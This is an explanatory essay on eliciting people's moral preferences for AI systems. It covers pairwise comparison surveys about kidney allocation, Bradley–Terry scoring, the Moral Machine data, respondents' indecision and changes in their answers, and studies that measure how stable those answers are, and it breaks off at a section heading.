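# Eliciting Moral Preferences for AI Systems: Why It Needs Its Own Methods, and How the Results Could Be Built In and Tested

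## What moral preference elicitation is and why it may need its own methods

Moral preference elicitation means asking people to judge choices in which others could be harmed, then fitting a model to their answers so that an AI system can predict how they would judge new cases. Researchers have tried it on allocating donor kidneys, rationing medical care in a pandemic, and deciding what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. The aim is a system that decides roughly as its stakeholders (the people who run it, use it or are affected by its decisions) think it should.

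Market researchers, health economists and builders of recommendation systems have long asked people to choose between options and inferred from their choices what they value. Moral preference elicitation uses the same tools, but researchers disagree about how well they carry over from choosing a film to choosing who gets a kidney.

### One kidney, two patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients who needed a kidney transplant and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of these pairs. Patient A has three elderly dependents, has waited five years and would be able to work 10 hours a week after the transplant. Patient B has no dependents, has waited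 one year and would be able to work 30 hours a week. Both would gain 25 years of life.

A question of this kind is called a pairwise comparison. It is forced when, as here, the respondent has to pick one of the two. The listed properties of each patient are called features. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two experiments, 82 people recruited online answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers drew the feature values for most pairs at random.

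Boerstler and colleagues count these choices as moral for several reasons. A patient who misses out may get sicker or die waiting. People attach moral importance to some of the features, such as past crimes or heavy drinking. Respondents were also judging who *should* get the kidney, rather than saying who they would give it to. Keswani and colleagues define a moral preference more generally as a person's view of the right thing to do when the action could seriously harm someone other than the person choosing. They acknowledge that "judgment" would work as well. "Preference" is the usual term in computer science, but decision theorists use it for preferences between outcomes, whereas these surveys deal with actions.

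### From answers to scores

To turn such answers into a model, researchers assume that a respondent chooses as if they score each patient and pick the one with the higher score. The rule that produces the score is called a utility function. The most common form is linear, meaning that the score is the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by a weight. The following weights for one respondent are invented for illustration.

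| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 0.02 | 10 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Life years gained | 0.05 | 25 | 25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Elderly dependents | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Years waiting | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Score | | | | 3.15 | 1.95 |

Someone who followed the scores without fail would choose A every time. People are less regular than that, so most models convert the difference between the scores into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to work on paired comparisons by two statisticians in the 1950s, does it with this formula, where u(A) and u(B) are the scores:

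P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The difference here is 1.2, and e^−1.2 is about 0.30, so the predicted chance of choosing A is 1/1.30, or about 0.77. Equal scores would give 0.5. The score difference is also the natural logarithm of the odds, so the odds are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1 in A's favor. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, write the model for kidney patients in this log-odds form. They multiply each feature's weight by the difference between the two patients on that feature, then add the results to get the log-odds.

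The formula uses only the differences between the two patients. Both would gain 25 years, so life years cancel out, and this question can't show how much the respondent cares about them. Doubling all four weights doesn't change which patient the respondent prefers in any pair, but it raises the predicted chance of choosing A to about 0.92. If two respondents agree on what is important, the one with larger weights chooses more consistently.

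In practice, the researcher estimates the weights from the respondent's answers using logistic regression, a standard statistical procedure that finds the weights that make those answers most probable. A respondent who chose B here and mostly favored the patient with longer working hours in other comparisons would get a larger weight on work. If the weights were 0.08 per work hour and 0.1 per dependent, with the other two unchanged, B would lead by 0.9 points and the probability of choosing A would fall to about 0.29.

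In this model, "utility" is a score that summarizes a respondent's choices. Respondents don't have to believe in utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. For example, some of the kidney questions listed each patient's past serious crimes. If a respondent gives lower priority to patients with such crimes, the model assigns that feature a negative weight, although an old conviction may have no bearing on how much good the kidney will do. Keswani and colleagues use the same example to make this point.

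A weighted score can represent even strict priorities. Someone who decides by full years of waiting, and considers dependents only to break ties, makes the same choices as someone who gives 10 points for each full year and 1 point for each dependent, as long as everyone has fewer than ten dependents. However, Keswani and colleagues leave to future work the question of how well elicitation performs when the model contains explicit moral constraints, such as an absolute prohibition.

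### Where the practice came from

The best-known data of this kind came from the Moral Machine, a website that scientists launched in 2016. It collected answers for 18 months, according to the news service Inside Science. Each visitor saw 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes would kill one of two groups, and chose the outcome they thought preferable. The groups differed in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

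*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions, from 233 countries and territories, about whom a self-driving car should spare. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The preference for the young conflicts with rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which forbid any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that lawmakers should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, but did not conclude that lawmakers should yield to the public.

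The website was meant to find out what people think. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, were the first to publish on its data, which they used to automate the decision. Ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles that an engineer could program in, so Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using people's opinions instead. They fitted a linear model to each of 1,303,778 voters, using 18,254,285 comparisons and a bell curve in place of the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry. They then averaged the weights, which is one of several ways to combine votes, to get a single model fast enough for a car to use in an emergency.

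The data were thin for that purpose, since each voter had answered only about 14 questions and each outcome had 23 features. To see how much data such models need, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose true weights they knew, with ten features per option. The learned models picked the same collective winner as the true ones in 84.3% of test cases after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% after 100. They could not repeat this check on the real voters, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen in a case they never saw. For the real data, they reported instead that the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of two-way choices. This shows that averaging lost little, but not that the individual models were right about the voters, let alone about ethics. Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledged other limits, including hurried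 and poorly informed users, and features such as gender and profession that arguably should not decide who lives.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and Abeliuk (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, dealt with the shortage of answers by assuming that a person's values resemble those of the person's group, so other people's answers help fill the gaps. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still follows the same basic approach. It uses Moral Machine votes to fit one Bradley–Terry model per country, and keeps the 137 countries that had at least 1,000 complete scenarios and a model that did no worse than random guessing, predicting at least half of the answers it was fitted to.

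*From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) examines the leap from asking people structured questions to claiming that the public has taken part in designing a system. It sets out ten dimensions for judging that participation.

### What sets moral preferences apart

A film recommender and a kidney allocation model can use the same formula, but the first reason to treat them differently is whom the choice affects. Someone choosing a film picks whatever they expect to enjoy most. A respondent choosing which patient should get a kidney gains nothing either way, and Keswani and colleagues describe the judgment as one that aims to be impartial and fair. Respondents may not achieve this, but the aim changes what counts as a good answer. A viewer can reasonably like a film because it is set in their home town, but a respondent who favors patient A because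 both of them look after elderly parents may have given a biased answer. A model that learns this bias accurately has learned something it should not use.

*Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reviews a decade of experiments in which people played anonymous one-off games for money. Players cooperated, told the truth and paid to punish cheats, and a wish to follow their own standards of right and wrong explains this better than a concern for how much the others earned. These results count against treating a moral preference as an ordinary preference that includes other people's welfare, which is roughly how economists long explained unselfish behavior. If the same holds for surveys, a list of outcomes for each patient may leave out part of what respondents base their answers on.

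Moral judgments are also harder to check than predictions of taste. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied members of MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota, who predicted how they would rate films they had not seen and later rated them. Across 551 such cases, the members' predictions correlated 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.59 for the best recommender. The eventual ratings showed which predictions were better. A choice about which patient should receive a kidney has no equivalent check, because the respondent never experiences the result and no agreed theory of ethics determines which patient was the right one. A researcher can test only whether the model predicts the respondent's other answers, and a model can do that well while reproducing the respondent's mistakes.

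Errors in modeling moral preferences also harm people other than the respondent. When a recommender misjudges someone's taste, that person has a dull evening and can then correct the recommender or ignore it. When a model misjudges a respondent's moral views, the harm falls on the patient who does not get the kidney, and that patient probably never saw the survey. Keswani and colleagues infer that moral uses require a higher standard of accuracy than most others.

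The line between moral and ordinary preferences is not sharp. People who vote on self-driving cars will also ride in them, and many ordinary purchases harm somebody. A difference in subject matter also doesn't show that the mathematics has to differ. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*. They had 25 students in Zurich make two kinds of choices in a brain scanner. In the financial task, the students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In the moral task, they decided whether to end the life support of a coma patient whose organs could save up to ten others. The patient's criminal record varied from none to serial killing.

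Ugazio and colleagues fitted the same form of equation to both tasks. It divides the size of the benefit, in francs or in lives, by one plus the student's discount rate times their own rating of the delay or of the criminal record. It fitted both tasks very well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 for money and 0.96 for lives. But students' discount rates in the two tasks were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and the brain activity that tracked the two kinds of value was partly in different regions.

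This complicates both positions. If one formula describes both kinds of choice, a method built around it might work for both. But a model of how someone handles money would be useless for predicting their moral choices. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation, and the researchers note that the tasks differed in other ways: only one task was medical, and only that task concerned other people.

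### Three assumptions that may fail

Keswani and colleagues presented their argument in October 2024 at a conference on AI, ethics and society. It directly addressed active learning, which chooses each question by how much we are likely to learn from its answer, given the answers so far. Such methods usually assume that preferences are stable, that the model class (the set of decision models the method can fit) contains something close to the respondent's real way of deciding, and that noise in the answers is limited. Keswani and colleagues doubt that moral preferences reliably meet these conditions. The plain Bradley–Terry model from the kidney example depends on the same conditions, however the questions are chosen, and the example shows what goes wrong when they aren't met.

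Stability comes first because everything else depends on it. Fitting one set of weights to sixty answers makes sense only if the respondent's weights stayed the same throughout. Few people have had to choose between two kidney patients, and psychologists have found that people facing unfamiliar choices often form their preferences as they choose. Suppose the respondent from the table decides, after thirty questions, that a patient's family should not matter. The weight on dependents drops from 0.4 to zero, and A and B now tie at 1.95 points each. A single model fitted to all sixty answers would put the weight somewhere in between, which would be wrong both before and after the change.

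A linear score adds features up one at a time. A respondent might give dependents extra weight only when the patient is young, an example that Keswani and colleagues use, and no single weight on dependents can express that. The kidney question above also does not mention age, so this respondent would have to guess it, and the model has no access to the guess. Misspecification is a mismatch between how the respondent actually decides and every model the method can fit. Asking more questions does not fix it, because the method can only find the best of the wrong models.

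The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some noise in a respondent's answers. In the worked example, the predicted chance that the respondent chooses B is nearly a quarter. But the model assumes that noise is frequent when the scores are close and rare when they are far apart, so it does not fit a respondent whose weights change from one question to the next. In the 2024 paper's simulations, active learning kept its advantage over random questions when the assumptions failed mildly, but often lost it when they failed badly.

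Keswani and colleagues draw two brief recommendations from this. The first is to build elicitation methods specifically for moral preferences. The second is to carry out separate technical analyses of the mechanisms for putting the learned preferences into a system, to establish whether they are feasible under real-world conditions, since learning preferences is only one part of making an ethical AI tool. For example, a hospital that keeps no record of its patients' elderly dependents could not use a model that relies on that information, even if the model predicted a respondent's answers perfectly.

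### Are ordinary preferences any better behaved?

An obvious objection is that none of these failures is unique to morality. *You Know What You Will Like* reports that when MovieLens members rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart, the two ratings matched exactly only 49% of the time, though they put a member's films in the same order 86% of the time. Choices about money can look worse. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people who faced the same risky choice a second time, when they were close to indifferent, repeated their earlier answer in 70.8% of cases, and reversal rates of up to a third are common in that literature. For comparison, Boerstler and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answer to controversial kidney questions around 10–18% of the time.

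These figures do not show that moral preferences are more stable than non-moral ones. The experimenters picked risky choices that were hard for each individual, whereas the controversial kidney pairs were ones that divided the group, which can happen even when no member finds the choice hard. Another comparison suggests that moral preferences are less stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found a correlation of 0.66 between people's judgments of life-and-death dilemmas and their judgments about a week later, while the repeated film ratings correlated 0.86 across years. But people love some films and hate others, and this wide range of ratings raises the correlation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also allow that some of the instability they found may be measurement error. Because the numbers come from different tasks on different scales, they can't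 be used to rank the two kinds of preference by stability.

To support the claim that people form preferences as they go, Keswani and colleagues (2024) cite work on moral judgment alongside articles from the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* and the *Journal of Consumer Research*. They concede that instability, noise and misspecification can also arise with non-moral preferences. But they respond that they based the particular challenges they simulated on findings from moral philosophy and psychology, and that errors can do undue harm because the applications carry high stakes.

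The argument from high stakes supports a stricter standard more clearly than it supports a separate method. A patient choosing between two cancer treatments also faces high stakes, and in that case it might be sensible to use the ordinary tools with more questions and better checks. Special methods would be justified only if eliciting moral preferences went wrong in ways that the ordinary tools are not built to handle.

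The best reason for separate methods is probably that changes of mind need different treatment when the preferences are moral. A recommender can follow a user's latest tastes regardless of why they changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in the 2025 study, argue that a system built on moral judgments should follow changes that come from reflection and disregard those that come from fatigue, but we can't tell which is which from a list of choices. Another possible reason is that people have no later experience to check their moral answers against. Both are reasons to collect more than choices, though neither shows that the usual model is wrong about the choices themselves.

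A more direct test would be to use the same method on both kinds of question. The comparison with 25 students in Zurich did this on a small scale. *From Weights to Words* (2026) did it on a larger one, using the same experimental design with 450 people for moral dilemmas and 449 for films.

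## What to ask: forced choices, indecision and views about the whole rule

Most of the moral surveys described so far make people choose between two options. These questions are easy to understand, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the answers directly into weights. But a single forced choice reveals little about the thinking behind it.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists commonly take diverting the trolley as a sign of utilitarian reasoning, and leaving it alone as a sign of deontological reasoning, which treats some acts as wrong whatever their consequences. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the choice can't show how someone reasoned. If people split evenly, it could be that half reasoned each way, that everyone answered at random,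 or that everyone tried to do the most good and got it wrong half the time.

After a respondent has compared sixty pairs of kidney patients, a researcher can tell which patient features affect the answers and roughly by how much. But the researcher can't tell from these answers alone whether the respondent had a settled view about a given pair, or whether that view was about the pair itself rather than how the whole system should share out kidneys.

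### From priorities to an answer

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model both problems. They start from the decision rule that a designer ultimately needs, which is a policy covering every case the system may meet. In their model, a respondent has several priorities about that rule, such as saving as many people as possible, protecting family members, or spreading harm fairly across groups. Each priority is a ranking of all possible rules, expressed as a score for each, and has a weight for its importance to the respondent. The weights add up to one.

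Now a researcher asks whether patient A or patient B should get a kidney. The respondent's priorities concern whole rules, so the respondent has to work out what each one implies for this case. Take a single priority with score u, and some rule F that settles all the other cases in a particular way. The priority's support for A, given F, is

u(F with A chosen here) − u(F with B chosen here)

The respondent doesn't know what the rule will do in other cases, so the model assumes that they consider every possible F and combine the results into one number, such as the average. Nobody literally does this, but the step stands in for whatever people do when they answer a question about one case without knowing how the rule treats the others.

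The respondent then multiplies each priority's evidence by its weight and adds up the results separately for A and B. If the sum of the two totals is small, the respondent is indifferent. If the sum is substantial but the gap between the totals is a small share of it, the respondent is in conflict. The example below uses invented totals and a threshold of 0.25 for both tests, the value used in some of Flanigan and Si's simulations.

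| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Sum | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Prefers A |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Indifference |

A Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap, so it treats the bottom two rows as nearly the same close call, although one respondent is torn and the other doesn't care. Flanigan and Si illustrate the difference with a trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers, and one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

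They prove that their model reduces to Bradley–Terry and its relatives exactly when two conditions hold. Each priority must give the same evidence about a case whatever the rule does elsewhere, and both thresholds must be zero, so the respondent always has an answer. The rest of their analysis drops these conditions one at a time.

### Ten kidneys and no right answer

Flanigan and Si call a priority inseparable when the decision it supports in one case can change depending on what happens in others. Proportionality is inseparable because whether a group has borne its share of the harm depends on all the cases together. Egalitarianism, the wish that nobody should end up with too little in the long run, is also inseparable. Equal treatment is too, because it requires the same decision in two cases that differ only in, say, a patient's ethnicity.

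In an invented example, a patient from the north of a region and a patient from the south need the same kidney in each of ten cases, and the one who doesn't get it stays on dialysis. A respondent wants each side to lose five times, so a rule's penalty is the square of the difference between the north's losses and five. What should happen in the tenth case?

| North's losses in the other nine | Penalty if north loses the tenth | Penalty if south loses the tenth | Fairer loser |
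|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | North |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | North |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | South |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | South |

There are 512 ways to decide the other nine cases. Fairness favors the southern patient in 256 of them and the northern patient in the other 256. Swapping north and south in any of the 512 gives the other patient an advantage of the same size, so the average advantage is zero. The same is true of each of the other nine cases, so a respondent with a perfectly clear view about the rule has no view about any single question.

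Now suppose the respondent also slightly prefers younger patients, with a weight of 0.1 on age and 0.9 on fairness, and the southern patient is the younger one every time. Fairness cancels out of every answer, so the data reflect only the preference for youth. The researcher fits a model, concludes that this person cares only about age, and builds a rule that gives all ten kidneys to the south. With each priority scored from 0 to 1, the even split that the respondent wanted is worth 0.95 to them, and the learned rule is worth 0.10.

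Flanigan and Si prove a general version of this for priorities whose evidence divides into equal and opposite halves, all of the same size. (The sizes vary in the kidney example, but the cancellation works in the same way.) Removing such a priority while keeping the others in proportion changes only the overall level of noise in the answers, which the researcher doesn't know anyway. The priority's true weight could therefore be anything from zero to just under one. More data won't help, and neither will a learning method that allows for this possibility, if it has only pairwise comparisons.

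Other inseparable priorities do affect the answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose the north has more patients, and the respondent thinks it should take six of the ten losses. Across the 512 possibilities, the respondent then favors the southern patient somewhat more often than not in each of the ten cases. A standard model therefore concludes that the south should always win, which gives a 10–0 split instead of the 6–4 split the respondent wanted.

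These results depend on the assumption that respondents treat all possible background rules alike, including ones that no hospital would adopt. Real people probably imagine something more specific. Someone who thinks the current system already treats the south unfairly will lean toward southern patients, and then their sense of fairness does show up in the data. But the standard model will represent it as a preference for southerners. This is a different mistake, and it may be no smaller.

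There is some evidence that people look across cases. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants met three people wired up for painful electric shocks. Participants could let two of them receive a shock or redirect it to the third, and they faced this choice twice. About a third switched the second time, mainly to share out the pain. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn, one of the experimenters, quotes a participant who "consciously decided to do the opposite" of their first choice. A pairwise model would treat these switches as noise. The urge to even things out is probably weaker in a kidney survey, where the patients are new each time, but a respondent who has just turned down three heavy drinkers in a row may well feel that the fourth is due a kidney.

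This problem also arises outside moral preferences. Flanigan and Si point out that scholars of committee elections have long worried about voters who want a balanced committee and can't express that one seat at a time. Someone picking films for a festival has the same problem, though someone choosing a film for tonight mostly doesn't. But anyone judging a rule for allocating kidneys is judging how it treats many people, and fairness between them is an obvious concern.

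### People who would rather not choose

The other condition was that respondents always have an answer. Flanigan and Si checked 20 interviews about kidney allocation by Keswani and colleagues, each covering three comparisons, for signs of indecision such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and signs on two or more comparisons in eight. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Recording only the participants' choices would have hidden how hard they found them. But people hedge a lot when thinking aloud, so this doesn't show that 18 people had no answer.

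In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied how people answer when they don't have to choose between patients. They asked 122 people 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. Sixty had to choose a patient, while the other 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in about 30% of their answers.

The usual assumption is that people who decline to choose see the options as equal. If so, giving half of each coin-flip vote to each patient should reproduce the forced results. It doesn't. The more popular patient would get 77% of the votes that way, against 83% when everyone had to choose. Throwing the coin flips out overshoots, at 89%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped the coin picked the popular patient about 71% of the time when they had no coin. So they did lean one way, but preferred not to act on it. (The significance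 test pooled all the votes, as if one person's 15 answers were independent, so it probably overstates the certainty.)

In their most telling example, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, respondents overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flip a coin if they have that option. A model fitted to the forced answers would learn to deny someone a kidney over one extra drink a week, which most of these respondents didn't want.

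McElfresh and colleagues then proposed five models of when people decline to choose. People might decline when the two patients' scores are close, when they are far apart, when both are low, when both are high, or when neither patient is clearly better on every feature. They fitted each model to 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The close-scores model predicted best for 29 people, the both-high model for 22, and the every-feature model for nobody. A neural network, included as a benchmark, was best for 30, though it badly overfitted many of the other people's answers. Each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, so it is uncertain which model best describes any one person, but it seems unlikely that indecision means the same thing for everyone.

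In these models, indecision usually depends on comparing one overall score per patient. Flanigan and Si keep the priorities separate, which lets them explain *why* the scores are close. They describe their notion of conflict as a hybrid of the close-scores and both-high models. The failure of the every-feature model, which is also about conflicting considerations, doesn't necessarily count against theirs, because it lets a trivial feature block a decision, whereas their model weighs the considerations first. The bigger difference is that McElfresh and colleagues fitted their models to people's choices, while Flanigan and Si tested theirs on simulated respondents.

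### What forcing an answer costs

In those simulations, each artificial respondent had known weights on five features. The learner assumed a Bradley–Terry model and chose its questions by active learning. Respondents who were conflicted or indifferent about a question answered it in some other way. Flanigan and Si measured how much worse the learned rule's choices were than the best available ones, as a share of the range between best and worst.

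| How the respondent settles an undecided case | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important priority that favors one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, and someone building a film recommender could reasonably accept them. For kidney allocation, the worst-case losses in the right-hand column are more worrying because a patient would bear them. The learned weights were also quite inaccurate, with errors of 14–24% of the largest possible error. Respondents who favored people like themselves pulled the weights toward their own features in 35 of 40 runs. A designer who treats the weights as a measure of what someone values would be misled even where the choices are nearly right.

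Flanigan and Si then let the simulated respondents report indecision, and gave the learner a model of when it occurs. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights (maximum 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. The forced-choice learner's error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its respondents answered exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes. Discarding the undecided answers led to a larger error, 0.34.

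"I'm torn" narrows down the weights a lot because it shows that the two sides are nearly balanced, while "A" shows only which side has more evidence behind it. It made almost no difference whether respondents said which kind of indecision they had. The advantage disappeared when the thresholds were so high that respondents were undecided about nearly everything.

It is hard to say how much of this would hold for real people. The simulated respondents report their state honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people might click "undecided" to save effort, and that the gains may be smaller when questions are chosen at random. I expect a real survey to need fewer questions with the "undecided" option than without it, but not four times fewer.

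### Options nobody offered

Sometimes people can't choose because they want something that isn't among the options. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two more options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something from both sides. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a stakeholder whom the original options ignored. Graduate students and graduates wrote the additions for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

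The researchers recruited 31 people, aged 19 to 34, for two separate experiments, one offering the original two options and the other offering all four. Five people judged each dilemma. When given four options, the group chose one of the two added options in 60.4% of dilemmas where people had written the additions and 62.2% where GPT-5 had. It chose compromises in about 35–38% of dilemmas and reframings in about 25%.

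People choosing at random would have left the original pair half the time, because two of the four options were new. The new options also had to ease the conflict between the original two, which probably made them more attractive. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment can't show who changed their mind, but it does show that the original pair often left out what people would have picked. Choi and colleagues also cite an experiment with 1,745 people about a war dilemma, in which 71% chose an intermediate option at least once.

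A hospital can't split a kidney between two patients, but over many cases it can compromise by alternating, holding a lottery or setting shares. These compromises exist only at the level of the rule, so a question about two patients never offers them. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes a broader criticism of algorithms that assign students to schools. It argues that satisfying individual preferences for scarce places can get in the way of distributive justice, so the public needs more expressive ways to take part than ranking the available options.

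### Wording, order and real stakes

Even with good options, people's answers depend on how the researcher describes the scenario. In trolley problems, people's judgments are known to depend on the role of the person who has to act. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the same problem into a more familiar setting and found that this effect reversed. Weights learned from one scenario may therefore not carry over to another with the same structure.

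McElfresh and colleagues say it is well known that the order of questions and the set of choices affect the preferences people express. The two studies they cite are from environmental economics, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to morality. Shuffling the questions and options, as Choi and colleagues did with their options, keeps order from biasing the group's results, but it doesn't remove the effect on individual respondents.

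Hypothetical answers may also be a poor guide to what people would do. In *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys*, Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant (2018) had 208 people answer standard dilemmas and later face a new one, either on paper or in the laboratory. They could let five mice get an electric shock or shock one other mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know that. The hypothetical answers did not predict what people did in the laboratory, but the published version, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, reports that they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision.

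The study drew several replies. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected that it hadn't asked for moral judgments, and cited an earlier dilemma of theirs that had real meals at stake and gave the opposite result. The first objection matters here because someone can believe that shocking one mouse is right and still be unable to press the button. An allocation system needs the belief, since the respondent won't be the one who acts. A gap between judgment and behavior is therefore less damaging for moral preference elicitation than it first appears.

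In the newer experiment with human volunteers, hypothetical answers moderately predicted real choices, which also qualifies the 2018 finding. Participants gave reasons that the standard dilemmas leave out. Some thought that pain is easier to bear in company, so the pair should take the shock. Others didn't want to be responsible for picking a victim. Bostyn reports that someone's first decision did not help predict their second. Even sincere answers to an isolated, hypothetical question may miss considerations that people find decisive once they see the whole situation.

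More realistic questions might narrow the gap. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* tested dilemmas based on historical events. Participants found these more plausible than trolley problems, spent longer on them and could take them more seriously. This doesn't establish that their answers were also more stable, or closer to what they would endorse on reflection.

### What a better question would look like

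The easiest improvement is to let people say that they can't decide, but the wording matters. "Flip a coin" is a poor way to record indecision, because someone may choose it as the fairest way to decide between two patients, while someone who is badly torn may find it appalling. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which put kidney questions to language models, also tried "Both patients deserve the kidney", which is a different claim. A survey could offer "I'm torn" and "It makes no difference to me" as separate answers. The distinction hardly sped up learning in the simulations, but a designer could still use it. The system can do whatever is convenient when people are indifferent, but it may be better to leave the case to a human when they are torn.

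To learn people's views about the whole rule, researchers need to ask about it as a whole. In the ten-kidney example, no number of comparisons would reveal that the respondent wants an even split, but asking how many of the ten losses should fall on the north would. Researchers could also show people what the system has decided so far and then ask about the next patient, or have them compare the overall results of two policies.

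Flanigan and Si propose to go further and ask for the priorities directly. The respondent would first describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. The researcher would translate each priority into a scoring function and use pairwise comparisons only to estimate the weights. Each answer, including "I'm torn", would rule out some combinations of weights. If the respondent mentioned a new priority while explaining an answer, the researcher would add it to the list and reinterpret the earlier answers. This would fix the 6–4 problem, because the model would include the fairness priority and wouldn't count its effect as a preference for southerners. The researcher would still need another kind of question to find the weight of a priority that cancels out completely.

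The weak point is translating what a respondent says into a way of ranking rules. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that the larger group should survive in as many cases as possible, or that a rule fails if it ever sacrifices the larger group. The two readings rank rules differently, and Flanigan and Si concede that the respondent may not know which they meant. Flanigan and Si suggest that the learner stay uncertain between the readings and ask again when the difference would change a decision. They leave the design of that conversation to future experiments with people.

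## When people change their answers

A survey that asks even a good question only once can't show whether the respondent would give the same answer on another day. Suppose a doctor says on Monday that patient A should get the kidney and on Wednesday that patient B should, although nothing about the patients has changed. A model fitted to Monday's answers will predict the wrong answer for Wednesday, and the designer doesn't know which answer the model should predict.

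In most moral surveys for AI systems, people answer only once. Boerstler and colleagues, and a year later Keswani and colleagues, brought people back for several sessions and showed them the same kidney patients each time, mixed in with new ones.

### The same patients, up to twenty times

In both of Boerstler and colleagues' ten-session experiments, the same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first experiment and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the list of features to make the pairs harder to recognize. They kept only respondents who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 of the 30 people in the first experiment and 52 of the 82 in the second.

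They chose three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In one easy pair, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B would gain five. A also had more dependents, a longer wait and a healthier weight, and B's only advantage was ten more hours of work a week. Respondents chose A 99% of the time. In one hard pair, A would gain slightly more life and had one more dependent, but B had waited longer and could work 30 hours a week instead of 10. The answers split 63 to 37.

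Response stability is the share of times a person gives their own most common answer to a repeated pair. In the second experiment, it averaged 99.0–99.6% for the easy pairs and 85.8–87.9% for the hard ones. In the first experiment, only one of the three supposedly hard pairs really divided people, and its stability was 89.7%.

Individual respondents varied widely around these averages. On each hard pair in the second experiment, between a quarter and two-fifths of respondents never changed their answer, while about one in seven scored below 70%. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Careless clicking explains little of this, because people had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

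### Why the score flatters people

A stability of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because even random answers usually score above 50%, the lowest possible score. The formula measures how often people chose whichever patient they chose more often, and someone who flips a coin will usually choose one patient more often than the other. Over ten repetitions, a coin-flipper's results look like this:

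| Split of ten answers | How often it happens | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 50% |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 60% |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 70% |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 80% |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 90% |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 100% |

Random answers score about 62% on average. This average moves toward 50% with more repetitions, so it is about 59% for someone who saw a pair 20 times in the second experiment. With only six repetitions, it is about 66%. A score of 80% over six to ten repetitions is therefore less than halfway from random answers to perfect consistency.

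### Haste, complexity and close calls

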